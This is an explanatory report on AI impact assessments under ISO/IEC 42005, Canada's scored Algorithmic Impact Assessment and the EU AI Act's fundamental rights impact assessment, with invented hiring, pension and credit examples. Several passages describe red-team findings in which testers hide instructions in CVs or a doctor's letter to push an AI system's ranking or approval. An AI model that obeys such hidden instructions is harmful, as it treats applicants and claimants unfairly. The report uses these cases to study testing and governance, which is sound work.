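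Clause 5.7 deals with thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. A sensitive use, which would normally include ranking job applicants, can have a significant adverse impact on people or society. A restricted use is one that laws, company policies or contracts constrain. According to CMS, organisations should base their thresholds on legal requirements, stakeholders' expectations, ethical frameworks and the state of the art, and document how they escalate difficult cases. Their approval procedure should specify who signs off and when outside validation is needed.

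Monitoring and review have their own clause, 5.12, but the public wording on updates is in 5.4.2. An organisation should consider reassessing a system after changes in:

- its intended use or its users;
- customers' expectations;
- the system itself, including its data, type, complexity or performance;
- the environment in which it operates;
- the wider context, such as laws, contracts, internal policies, interested parties, or the places and sectors in which the organisation works.

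The organisation should complete the new assessment before making the change. The supermarket could do this if its supplier gave notice before replacing the underlying language model. New attacks are harder to handle this way. If someone publishes a trick for fooling CV-ranking tools, the company's results may soon get worse even though its system hasn't changed. The list of update triggers is open-ended, so a careful organisation could add serious red-team findings to it.

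### What the assessment contains

Clause 6 covers the written assessment. The first part describes the system, its purpose, and its intended and unintended uses. The next parts cover data quality, algorithms and models, and the deployment environment, including the languages people will use. The assessment then covers interested parties, which the draft defines to include anyone who perceives themselves to be affected. A rejected job applicant who suspects the tool affected the outcome would therefore count, even if a recruiter made the decision.

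The table of contents in Standards Australia's *Information technology* (2025), an identical edition of ISO/IEC 42005, lists eight headings for benefits and harms: accountability, transparency, fairness and discrimination, privacy, reliability, safety, explainability, and environmental impact. Other headings cover system failures, reasonably foreseeable misuse, and measures to address harms and benefits. CMS adds that assessors should evaluate the magnitude and likelihood of each impact.

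Annex C offers a taxonomy for working through possible harms and benefits one objective at a time. Its factors include security, according to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025), but security does not have its own heading among the eight in clause 6. Assessors worried about attacks should therefore use both Annex C and clause 6. Annex D helps organisations coordinate the work with privacy, human rights, security and other assessments, so they don't have to describe the same data several times.

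Annex E is an example template of about seven pages. It follows the order of clause 6 up to and including failures and misuse, but has no separate heading for measures. An organisation that adopts it should probably add one, since an assessment should cover responses to harms as well as the harms themselves.

The headings still leave plenty of room for empty answers. Suppose the supermarket chain is Belgian and its tool will sort 40,000 applications a year into a top group and a bottom group. With invented figures, thin and good entries might look like this:

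| Heading | Thin entry | Good entry |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Helps us hire the best people | Sorts applications for shop jobs; recruiters decide whom to interview |
| Unintended uses | None | Choosing staff for promotion or dismissal, which the supplier's contract forbids |
| Data | Past applications | 80,000 applications from 2019 to 2024, with a record of whom the company hired; the tool may copy recruiters' old preferences |
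| Model | A leading AI model | Version 4.1, which the supplier built on another company's language model; we have not seen that company's test results |
| Deployment environment | Belgium | 140 shops, with applications in Dutch and French; the supplier tested only Dutch, so recruiters sort the French ones by hand |
| Interested parties | Applicants | Applicants, especially those returning from illness or childcare; recruiters; shop managers; the works council |
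| Fairness | The tool treats everyone equally | Of 300 past applicants with a career gap, the tool put 34% in the top group and recruiters put 41% there; of 900 without a gap, 52% and 50% |
| System failure | Errors are possible | Testers hid instructions in 200 CVs from the bottom group, and 31 moved to the top; after a fix, 2 did |
| Foreseeable misuse | Staff will receive a manual | Busy recruiters may ignore the bottom group; in a one-month trial they opened 6% of its applications |
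| Measures | Human oversight | Recruiters read a random tenth of the bottom group each month; the head of recruitment suspends the tool if they would have interviewed more than 5% of those people |

The good fairness entry contains two comparisons, whereas nobody could check the thin entry against anything. Recruiters also preferred applicants without a gap, but less strongly than the tool did. If a quarter of the 40,000 applicants have a gap, the seven-point difference between the tool and recruiters would keep about 700 more of them out of the top group each year. Some of that difference could be due to chance, since the sample size was 300.

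### Where testing and misuse appear

Neither the standard's headings nor the public clauses of the draft mention red-teaming or adversarial testing. The clauses on performing the assessment (5.8) and on failures and misuse (6.8.3) are available only to buyers and may mention it. Any reference is probably short, because failures and misuse share a single page of the published edition, while benefits and harms take up about three. Test results could still go under several headings, including reliability, fairness and system failure.

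NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* also supports this. It matches an earlier draft of the standard with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST found that clauses 5.8 and 6.8, including the part on misuse, correspond to the framework's entries on evaluating whether a system is trustworthy. It found no counterparts for choosing appropriate methods and metrics, or for managing risks from third parties, which matters to a company that buys its AI tool. NIST also left the entries on responding to risks blank, but the final draft has a clause on measures (6.9), so a blank entry is weak evidence that the standard omits a subject.

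The standard's public text does not prescribe a baseline either. NIST's framework has an entry on understanding a system's benefits and costs "compared with appropriate benchmarks". NIST matched that entry to the standard's clauses on the system, its purpose and its uses, none of which has a title about comparison. The supermarket would be deciding for itself to measure the tool against its recruiters.

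An organisation that applied the draft's definition of misuse literally could leave out attacks by outsiders, which are a large part of what red teams look for. In the draft, reasonably foreseeable misuse results from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". This fits recruiters who stop reading the bottom group, but it fits an applicant who hides instructions in a CV less well, because the tool's intended users are recruiters. The example therefore puts the applicant's attack under system failure. A note in the draft says that definitions of misuse vary by field, so the company could use a broader one.

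ISO and IEC cover testing in a separate series. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* gives an overview of testing AI systems, including how to produce standardised records that support audits. The scope of the red-teaming project, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, includes identifying risks and attack vectors, and planning and carrying out the exercise. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, also a project, concerns generative systems that answer text prompts with text. It covers red-teaming among other methods, and how to interpret and document the results, which impact assessors need most. Keeping testing separate is sensible because attack methods change faster than the questions an assessor asks about the people affected, but an employer who reads only 42005 may not think to commission a red team.

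### Short cards and long reports

An applicant who wants to know how the supermarket's tool might affect them is unlikely to read a long technical assessment. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested whether a short card works better. They first held three focus groups, in which a total of 12 people sketched cards and discussed what information they wanted. The resulting card gives the system's purpose and its risk level under the EU AI Act, then its benefits, risks, safeguards, data and models. It also includes instructions for reporting a problem, the date of the last edit, and a link to the full report.

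The researchers then recruited 235 people in the United States for an online experiment: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who roughly matched the population by age, sex and race. Each participant read a card about one invented system and a report about another. One system let supermarket customers pay by face recognition, and the other scanned licence plates in the car park. After each document, participants wrote an email of 50 to 250 words supporting or opposing the system. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee, and members of the public wrote to the organisation using the system.

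Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. The average times include both reading and writing.

| Group | Email quality, report → card | Time, report → card | Usability out of 100, report → card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 → 3.53 | 7 min 40 s → 6 min 5 s | 59 → 67 |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 → 3.59 | 9 min 55 s → 7 min 24 s | 58 → 69 |
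| Public | 1.91 → 2.92 | 6 min 34 s → 5 min 26 s | 49 → 63 |

All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card. Seventy percent of participants from the public preferred it, as did 58 percent of the developers and 58 percent of the compliance experts. Some participants found the report wordy and full of jargon, while others thought the card was too simple for a complex decision.

The improvement in email quality is large, but the test favoured the card in some ways. The raters belonged to the team that designed the card, and they scored emails partly on risks and safeguards, which the card sets out side by side. Participants also spent less than ten minutes on average with either document, while an ethics committee might study a report for days. The experiment measured how well people justified a recommendation, not whether the recommendation was right.

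Bogucka and colleagues do not think the card replaces detailed reports, particularly where an organisation needs evidence of compliance. For test results, the card mainly gives accuracy figures for a system's models, which don't show how many attacks testers tried or which version they attacked. The supermarket could use a card to tell applicants that the tool puts 34 in 100 people with a career gap in the top group, compared with 52 in 100 people without one. Bogucka and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who are less comfortable with numbers understand such frequencies better than percentages. The full report would include the number of hidden-text attacks, the software version and the retest.

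## Canada's scored questionnaire for government systems

ISO/IEC 42005 lets each organisation decide which of its systems are high-risk, whereas Canada's federal government uses a scoring system. Before a department uses an automated system to help decide who receives a disability pension, for example, its officials must fill in an online questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). Their answers produce a score, which places the system in one of four impact levels. The level determines many of the safeguards the department must adopt.

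The AIA is compulsory under the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada, a cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issued the directive, and its Secretariat maintains the questionnaire. The directive covers technology that assists or replaces human judgement in an administrative decision, so a tool that only makes recommendations to an officer can need an AIA. An administrative decision is one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples in the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* include assessing applications for benefits and opening an investigation into a person's conduct.

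The directive exempts systems still in a test environment and bodies that report to Parliament, such as the Office of the Auditor General. The Canada Revenue Agency is also outside the directive, although it is one of the country's largest users of automated decision-making software, according to *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide by Button, a company that helps governments complete these assessments.

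### Completing the questionnaire

The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another official named by the head of the department, is responsible for the AIA. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official guidance page, recommends that a team with varied expertise answer the questions. The department should consult its lawyers before it develops or buys the system.

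Officials complete the AIA twice, at the start of the design phase and again shortly before launch. Many questions change tense between the two. For example, officials first say whether they will test the system's performance for people with different disabilities, and later say whether they have. The department then publishes the second set of results in English and French on the government's open data site, the Open Government Portal.

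The questions cover effects on rights and freedoms, equality and privacy, health, economic interests and the environment. Officials rate each from "little to no impact" to "very high impact" and explain their rating. In the version in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), they must also identify the clients who would suffer most and, if they did not consult those clients, explain why.

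The main baseline is the service as it runs without the system. Officials report its current performance against its targets and describe how they expect automation to change it. They also say whether they considered a non-automated alternative and what would happen if they did not deploy the system. But the department's own targets determine what officials compare. If a pension office's only target is to answer applications within 16 weeks, its AIA could show faster service without showing whether the system makes more mistakes than the officers did.

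### Calculating the score

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the measures a department takes to reduce risk.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
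| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The risk answers add up to the raw impact score. If the mitigation score is below 80 percent of its maximum, the raw score stands. If it is 80 percent or more, which takes 62 of the 77 points, the department deducts 15 percent from the raw score. The result is the "current score", and its percentage of the maximum determines the level:

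- Level I, little to no impact: 0 to 25 percent;
- Level II, moderate impact: 26 to 50 percent;
- Level III, high impact: 51 to 75 percent;
- Level IV, very high impact: 76 to 100 percent.

The deduction can lower a system by one level at most. For example, a raw score of 80 percent falls to 68 percent, which moves the system from Level IV to Level III. A system with a raw score above about 88 percent stays in Level IV however many safeguards it has.

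A department can change a system's impact level only by completing a new AIA with updated information. Adopting the safeguards required at a level does not lower the level. Without this rule, a Level III system could drop to Level II because it has the human review required at Level III, and the department could then remove the review.

### An Employment Insurance example

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage the Employment Insurance workload describe a modified process that puts active claims first. Officers go ahead with recalculating a file if the client enquires about it, but this safeguard depends on the client knowing to ask.

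The system received a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. Its current score was also 30, so it had earned no deduction, and it landed in Level I. The department used an older version of the questionnaire, so the points do not convert exactly to the current one. Set against today's maximums, the calculation would be:

1. The mitigation score is 29 out of 77, or 38 percent. This is below 80 percent, so there is no deduction.
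2. The current score is therefore the raw score, 30.
3. 30 out of 169 is about 18 percent, which is Level I.

The system would need another 14 points to reach Level II. Risk questions are worth an average of 2.6 points at most, so changing one answer would probably not be enough.

Closer to a boundary, one answer can matter a great deal. Suppose a department has an invented tool for assessing disability pensions, with a raw score of 95:

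| | Mitigation score | Current score | Share of maximum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the changed answer | 61 of 77 | 95 | 56% | III |
| After the changed answer | 62 of 77 | 80.75 | 48% | II |

The department might earn the extra point by setting up a way for staff to give feedback on the tool, if a "yes" to that question is worth one point. It would then no longer need a human to make the final decision, even though the claimants and the harm they could suffer are the same. It must already have earned 61 points for other measures, but the weakness of the scoring is that those points have no effect on the level until the score reaches 80 percent.

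Risk answers can also change a system's level. A system with 42 points is in Level I, and one with 44 is in Level II. An official's choice between "moderate" and "high" for the effect on claimants' finances may therefore determine whether an outside expert reviews the system.

### Requirements at each level

The main differences between levels, under the directive's April 2023 text, are these:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
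|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | Human | Human |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |

Reviewers can come from universities, research organisations, other parts of government or specialist companies. The department must publish their review, or a plain-language summary, before launch. It can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

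Higher impact levels also require more individual explanations. At Level I, the department can publish a general explanation of common results, but at Level IV it must give clients an explanation with any decision that denies them a benefit or service, including how to challenge the decision.

The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to make senior officials more accountable. Under the 2023 text, Level II systems needed no special approval, Level III systems needed approval from the department's head, and Level IV systems needed approval from the Treasury Board. Button reports that the department's head must now approve Level II systems too.

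### Testing before launch

Testing requirements are the same at every level. The 2023 text requires every department to develop processes for testing its data and model for unintended biases and other factors that could unfairly affect the outcome. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed adding accuracy and possible infringements of human rights to the list. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the duty as testing for accuracy and bias at every level.

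Neither version of the directive's testing clause sets a pass mark or a minimum number of tests. During consultations on an earlier review, stakeholders told the Secretariat that departments needed guidance on different kinds of bias, such as statistical bias and bias in the human rights sense. For example, a pension tool could be equally accurate for English and French speakers and still discriminate if it relied on medical records that people in remote communities rarely have.

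Red-teaming is not among the listed requirements. Departments must assess security risks during development and could choose to include adversarial tests. The government also reserves the right to test proprietary software, or have outsiders examine it, when necessary for an audit, investigation or court case. That right would help a red team gain access after something had gone wrong, but it does not require red-teaming beforehand.

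Test results can affect the score only by changing officials' answers. Bias tests do this most directly, because officials report whether they have compared the system's performance for people of different genders, ages, races and languages, whether they found differences, and whether those differences are justified. They also describe any biases in the training data.

Red-team findings fit the questionnaire less well. Suppose testers hide instructions in a doctor's letter and get the system to recommend approving a weak pension claim in 12 out of 100 attempts. Officials might change their answer from "no" to "yes" on whether the system is an attractive target for malicious actors, and raise their rating of the harm from wrongly including people. But the answers, and so the score, could be the same if 60 attempts had succeeded. The 2025 questions do not mention adversarial tests or retests,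 so officials would have to describe the success rate and the fix in a free-text answer.

The score therefore does not measure residual risk. Two pension tools could both be in Level II even if one makes ten times as many mistakes as the other. The text boxes can hold the missing figures, so they are the first place to look, before the total, to find out how well a system works.

### Updates and the public record

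Departments must review, approve and update their AIAs on a schedule and when a system's functionality or scope changes. The directive sets no fixed interval. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people, operate in a fast-changing environment or fall into Level III or IV.

Adding a new benefit to the pension tool would clearly change its scope. If the supplier replaces the model but the tool keeps doing the same job, a department could argue that its functionality has not changed and wait for the next scheduled review. A newly discovered attack does not explicitly trigger an earlier review either. Departments have some of the records they would need in such cases, because the mitigation questions cover whether they log model changes and record the version used for each decision.

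Under the 2024 proposals, departments would document complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where officers overrode the system, and use these records to find and correct problems. For example, if officers override a pension tool in 4 percent of cases in January and 15 percent in June, the department has a reason to redo its assessment even if the software hasn't changed.

Departments have at least returned to some published records. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* includes these three:

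| Assessment | Released | Record modified |
|---|---|---|
| Work permits, including those for graduates | September 2023 | November 2024 |
| Veterans' disability benefits | January 2024 | November 2024 |
| Passport modernisation | April 2024 | June 2025 |

These dates are weak evidence that departments reassessed the systems, because a department can modify a record to correct a translation or replace a broken link. Two records from different departments also changed within a day of each other, which could point to an administrative update. A reader would have to compare the old and new answers to find out whether an assessment changed.

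The portal does not list all of the government's AI systems. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes an early version of a federal AI register, which officials compiled from AIAs, access-to-information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and other records. Some systems do not need an AIA, such as a translation tool that plays no part in an administrative decision. Button gives a compliance deadline of 24 June 2026 for systems that fall under the directive and that a department developed or bought before 24 June 2025.

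*Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the register, notes that the effectiveness of impact assessments depends on institutions' incentives and how they carry out the work. A department under pressure to clear a backlog has a reason to finish its AIA quickly, and publishing the result does little to counter that unless somebody outside the department reads it.

### Criticisms of the scoring

Some critics object to the questions themselves. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. The assessment began with yes-or-no questions that seemed subjective, such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high, and left no room for elaboration. Its questions about training data covered only the general type of data. The assessment therefore contained little about why the tool might produce bad results.

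The government has since dealt with part of this. The June 2025 update added more detailed questions and more space for explanations. The 2025 text does not include the question about high stakes, and officials must now explain how they checked whether their data represents the people they serve. However, they still answer only yes or no to whether an algorithm is difficult to interpret. The questionnaire is also longer than an earlier version, which had 51 risk and 34 mitigation questions. Officials told the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, that the AIA was a work in progress.

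Adding up points also lets low scores in some areas offset a severe harm in another, a problem that longer answers cannot solve. The data questions carry up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for impact. Suppose a system received the maximum for both impact and the type of decision, and nothing in the other four areas. Its total would be 60 points, or 36 percent, which is Level II. Yet the directive describes Level IV decisions as often having irreversible and perpetual effects. This case is extreme, since a system that harmful would almost certainly score points for using personal data. The designers could prevent the problem with an override, such as placing any system with a "very high" and irreversible impact on people's health in Level III or above. The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment avoids it by using no numeric score.

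Missing information also pulls scores down. The Secretariat tells officials who don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on risk questions, a department that knows less about its system can end up with a lower impact level. If a supplier will not tell the pension office whether its model continues to learn from new cases, for example, the office would choose the answer that adds the fewest points. Some questions now include an "unsure" option with space for an explanation, so readers can at least see the gap.

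The most serious objection is that departments score their own systems. A lower level means less work and fewer approvals, and many answers are matters of judgement. Teams could use an earlier online version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, as many times as they needed. This helps with planning, because a team can see early which features make a system risky, but it also lets the team try different answers until it gets the level it wants. Button lists the lack of independent verification and enforcement among the directive's weaknesses.

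The government's reply is to rely on guidance, evidence and oversight. The Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page lists a guide intended to "improve the consistency and quality of questionnaire responses". Departments should be ready to provide documents supporting their answers on request, and the Secretariat oversees compliance. Under its 2024 proposals, peer reviewers would also examine the AIA as well as the system, and departments would send the Secretariat a summary before launch explaining how their use of the system was fair and effective. Publication also lets journalists or welfare advisers challenge implausible answers.

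These measures discourage careless and dishonest scoring. They work best at Level II and above, where outside experts are involved. Level I requires no peer review, so a department that underestimates its system's impact can avoid the review most likely to catch the mistake. The Employment Insurance system, for instance, needed neither peer review nor notice to clients. Its low score may well be right, but the department that calculated the score also benefited from it. The Secretariat could test how common underscoring is by having a second team use the same documents to rescore a random sample of Level I assessments each year.

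## The European Union's fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires certain deployers of high-risk AI systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they start using them. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights sets out these rights, which include non-discrimination, the protection of personal data and access to a court. The deployer covers six points in writing and reports the results to a market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems. A FRIA doesn't produce a score, unlike Canada's questionnaire, whose score determines which safeguards apply.

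The duty comes from Article 27 of the act and does not apply yet. The EU has postponed its start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### Who has to carry one out

Annex III of the act lists high-risk uses of AI, including ranking job applicants, marking exams and deciding who receives welfare. *Article 27*, in the European Commission's online edition of the act, covers the systems in this annex except those for critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply. It applies to:

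- public bodies;
- private organisations that provide public services, such as a private school or hospital;
- organisations that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

A high-risk system therefore does not always need a FRIA. A city that uses AI to rank job applicants must do one, but a supermarket chain using the same tool need not, even though rejected applicants lose just as much. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, lists this limited scope as one of the article's weaknesses.

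A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk despite falling under Annex III, for example because it only checks whether a form is complete. The deployer then does not have to do a FRIA, but the provider must document its reasoning, which national authorities can request. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, such as credit-scoring systems.

### The six required elements

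Suppose a Spanish bank buys an AI system to score applicants for personal loans. With invented details, its FRIA might contain the following entries:

| Article 27(1) | What the bank must describe | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The process in which it will use the system | Online applications for loans up to €20,000; the system proposes approval or refusal, and a loan officer decides |
| (b) | How long and how often it will use the system | Three years from January 2028; 60,000 applications a year, or about 240 per working day |
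| (c) | The people and groups likely to be affected | All applicants, especially those with less than two years of credit history, such as young adults and recent immigrants |
| (d) | The specific risks of harm to them | The system wrongly refuses 8% of applicants who would repay, but 14% of those with a short history |
| (e) | How it will carry out human oversight | Officers see the main reasons for each proposed refusal, can overrule it and handle at most 40 files a day |
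| (f) | What it will do if the harm occurs | Applicants can request a second review, with an answer in ten working days; the head of lending can suspend the system |

The entries depend on each other. If 9,000 applicants a year have a short credit history and 7,200 of them would repay, a bank with a 14 percent error rate for this group wrongly refuses about 1,000 people. At the general rate of 8 percent, it would refuse 576. To calculate this, the bank needs the volume in point (b), the groups in point (c) and the error rates in point (d). It can then check whether the complaints desk in point (f) has enough staff.

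Point (f) concerns what happens after something has gone wrong. The two points address prevention mainly through human oversight in point (e), and a bank could satisfy the wording of both without asking whether it should use the system at all. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, wanted official guidance to stress that a FRIA's primary purpose is to prevent violations. It also recommended covering harms to groups and society. For instance, if several banks buy the same system, they may all wrongly refuse the same person.

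### What the provider must test

Most of the test evidence in a fundamental rights impact assessment comes from the provider. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them to an acceptable level. They must also test each system before it goes on the market, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined in advance. A provider might decide, for example, that the rate of wrongful refusals may differ by no more than three percentage points between men and women. The act sets no thresholds itself, so another provider could choose six points.

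Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness means roughly that the system keeps working when it receives faulty or unexpected data. Cybersecurity includes resisting outsiders who try to alter the system's results. Recital 74 adds that systems should perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, so one test before launch is not enough.

None of these articles mentions red-teaming, although a provider would struggle to show that a system resists attacks without trying some. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law that postponed the FRIA, mentions it only in a recital about the act's new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The recital allows legitimate red-teaming to check whether a system complies with the ban.

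Authorities also treat a system as complying with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it satisfies the relevant requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. The provider might then give the bank a declaration of conformity but no attack success rate.

### What reaches the deployer

The provider passes on its results through the instructions for use, and the deployer must take them into account when it describes the risks in point (d). *Article 13* lists what the instructions have to contain. It answers some of the bank's likely questions better than others:

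| The bank's question | Must the instructions answer it? |
|---|---|
| How accurate is the system, and by what measure? | Yes |
| What could make it less accurate or less secure? | Yes, for known and foreseeable circumstances |
| Could foreseeable misuse endanger people's rights? | Yes, for known or foreseeable circumstances |
| How well does it work for particular groups? | "When appropriate" |
| What data did the provider use for testing? | "When appropriate" |
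| Which changes has the provider already planned? | Yes, if it had set any by the initial conformity assessment |
| How many attacks did testers try, and how many worked? | Not listed |
| Did the fixes hold when testers attacked again? | Not listed |

Suppose the provider's testers find that applicants can raise their scores by rewording the description of their job, and that this works in 30 out of 200 attempts. Since the provider knows about the problem, it would have to tell the bank that such wording can affect accuracy. But it could do so in one sentence, without giving the number of attempts or the size of the effect, and the bank would then be unable to estimate how many loans the weakness might affect.

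The fuller record is in the technical documentation, which includes the provider's test reports. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this documentation is meant to let national authorities and notified bodies (independent organisations that assess products before sale) check that the system complies. Article 13 gives the bank no right to see it, and possibly nobody outside the provider will read it before launch. Among Annex III systems, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric ones, such as face recognition, so a provider of credit-scoring software assesses its own compliance.

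The bank would have stronger rights if it became a provider, for example by substantially modifying the system. The original provider would then have to inform it about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access for testing where this is relevant to compliance. An ordinary deployer isn't entitled to either, although it has to describe the risks of the same system. The bank may get even less information if the software company built the system on someone else's general-purpose model. The act requires the model's supplier and the software company to have a written agreement on the information and access the software company needs, but the bank is not a party to it. Even if the model's developer has sent the EU's AI Office a Model Report on the model's risks, Article 13 doesn't entitle the bank to a copy.

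A deployer can fill some of the gap with its own tests. Since the 2026 amendments, deployers of high-risk systems, and no longer only providers, may use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for and correct bias when this is strictly necessary. The amendments do not require them to run these tests. Before using such data, the bank must establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once it has corrected the bias. It could therefore tell the provider that the system refuses too many applicants from one ethnic group, but could not send the records that revealed the problem.

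### Baselines

Article 27 does not require a baseline for comparison. The provider chooses the thresholds in Article 9 as targets, and a system can meet its target while treating applicants worse than the process it replaces.

In the bank's case, the system wrongly refuses 14 percent of creditworthy applicants with a short history. If loan officers using the bank's old scorecard wrongly refused 18 percent, the new system would wrongly refuse about 290 fewer people a year. If they wrongly refused 10 percent, it would wrongly refuse about 290 more, and the six elements could look identical in both cases.

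The rate for the loan officers is hard to measure, because the bank doesn't normally learn whether a person it refused would have repaid. It could check a credit register a year later to see how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but those who got such loans may be more creditworthy than the rest. Lending to a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse would give better evidence, at the cost of some bad loans. The provider's 14 percent has the same problem, so the bank should ask how the provider obtained it.

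The DPIA comes closer to requiring a comparison. EU data protection law requires it to assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, which is hard to judge without considering alternatives. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, puts this analysis and the FRIA in one document. A bank using a combined form could describe its old scorecard once and refer back to it when assessing discrimination.

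### Updates and earlier assessments

The duty to carry out a FRIA applies to the first use of a system. Under Article 27(2), the deployer must update the information if it "considers" that any of the six elements has changed or is out of date. The deployer therefore judges when an update is needed, and there is no fixed interval for updates.

If the bank starts using the system for mortgages, its process, its applicants and the possible harm clearly all change. The effect of a new model version is less clear, since the loan process, the number of applications and the complaints procedure may stay the same. The risks in point (d) might change, but the bank would only know this if the provider reported new error rates or the bank ran its own tests. A newly published trick for raising credit scores could also make point (d) out of date, but the bank would have to learn of the trick to know this.

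This rule is weak because a deployer that monitors little will find few reasons to update its assessment. Article 13 helps a careful bank somewhat, because the instructions must cover planned changes, maintenance and software updates and, where relevant, explain how to collect and interpret the system's logs. The bank could schedule a review for each software update and set its own triggers, such as a rise of two percentage points in the refusal rate for people with a short credit history.

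Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the rule that deployers may, in similar cases, rely on earlier FRIAs or on the provider's impact assessment. A bank with branches in Seville and Bilbao should not need two analyses of the same loan process. If it opened a subsidiary in Finland, however, the earlier analysis might not be enough, because the applicants, credit records and complaints procedures could differ even if the software were identical.

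Relying on the provider's assessment is riskier. The provider knows its test results, but it has a commercial interest in a favourable assessment and cannot know how many files the bank gives each loan officer. The bank could reasonably reuse the provider's list of possible failures, but it would still have to write the entries on its own process, applicants, oversight and complaints.

### The 2026 amendments

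The amending law, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its recitals attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new date for systems in Annex III is 2 December 2027. The date for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028, but those systems need a FRIA only if they also fall under Annex III.

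Systems already on the market before the act's start date are also exempt, unless their design changes significantly after that date. According to the recitals of Regulation 2026/1744, this exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market, so later copies qualify too. On this reading, the bank would not need a FRIA for a credit-scoring system it bought in 2029 if another lender had started using that system in November 2027 and the design had stayed essentially the same. Providers therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and to avoid describing later changes as significant.

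For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, the exemption is temporary, and providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A welfare agency would therefore eventually need a FRIA for an old fraud model, although a bank might never need one for a credit model of the same age.

The amendments also changed how the FRIA relates to the DPIA. Under the original wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* reproduces, the FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already meets some of the obligations. Deployers may now insert cross-references to the DPIA or copy the relevant parts, so the bank would not have to describe its loan process twice. But a DPIA that contains little about discrimination cannot supply that part of a FRIA.

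### The draft template

On 16 November 2026, the Commission published a draft questionnaire to guide deployers through the assessment. The AI Office wrote it with input from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). According to the Commission's announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the questionnaire follows the structure of Article 27(1). Once it is final, deployers must use it to prepare the FRIA and to notify the authority of the results. The Commission also plans an online version on its information platform for the act.

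A draft explanatory notice accompanies the template and gives guidance on which deployers must carry out a FRIA, when they must do it, and how their duties relate to the provider's. This division of duties matters most for test evidence, because point (d) depends on information that may be available only to the provider.

Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The Commission also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the template on one of their own systems. It said that if it had to choose among the volunteers, it would seek a balance of uses, countries, and types and sizes of organisation. These trials could show whether a bank can answer the questions using the instructions it receives. In April 2025, ENNHRI had asked for public consultation on the template and for guidance to accompany it, and the Commission's November package provides for both.

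### Methods for rating the risks

Article 27 requires deployers to describe specific risks but does not prescribe a method for rating them. Mantelero (2026) offers one in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, a guidance note for researchers applying for EU funding. The Commission's research department issued the note in May 2026, with a warning that it is not official EU guidance.

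The assessor rates each affected right separately as low, medium, high or very high. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the rating depends on how likely harm is, how many people are exposed, how serious the effects are and how hard they are to repair. The method uses no numeric scores and does not average results across rights. An annex gives examples from 35 articles of the Charter and lists credit scoring among the uses that can affect consumer protection.

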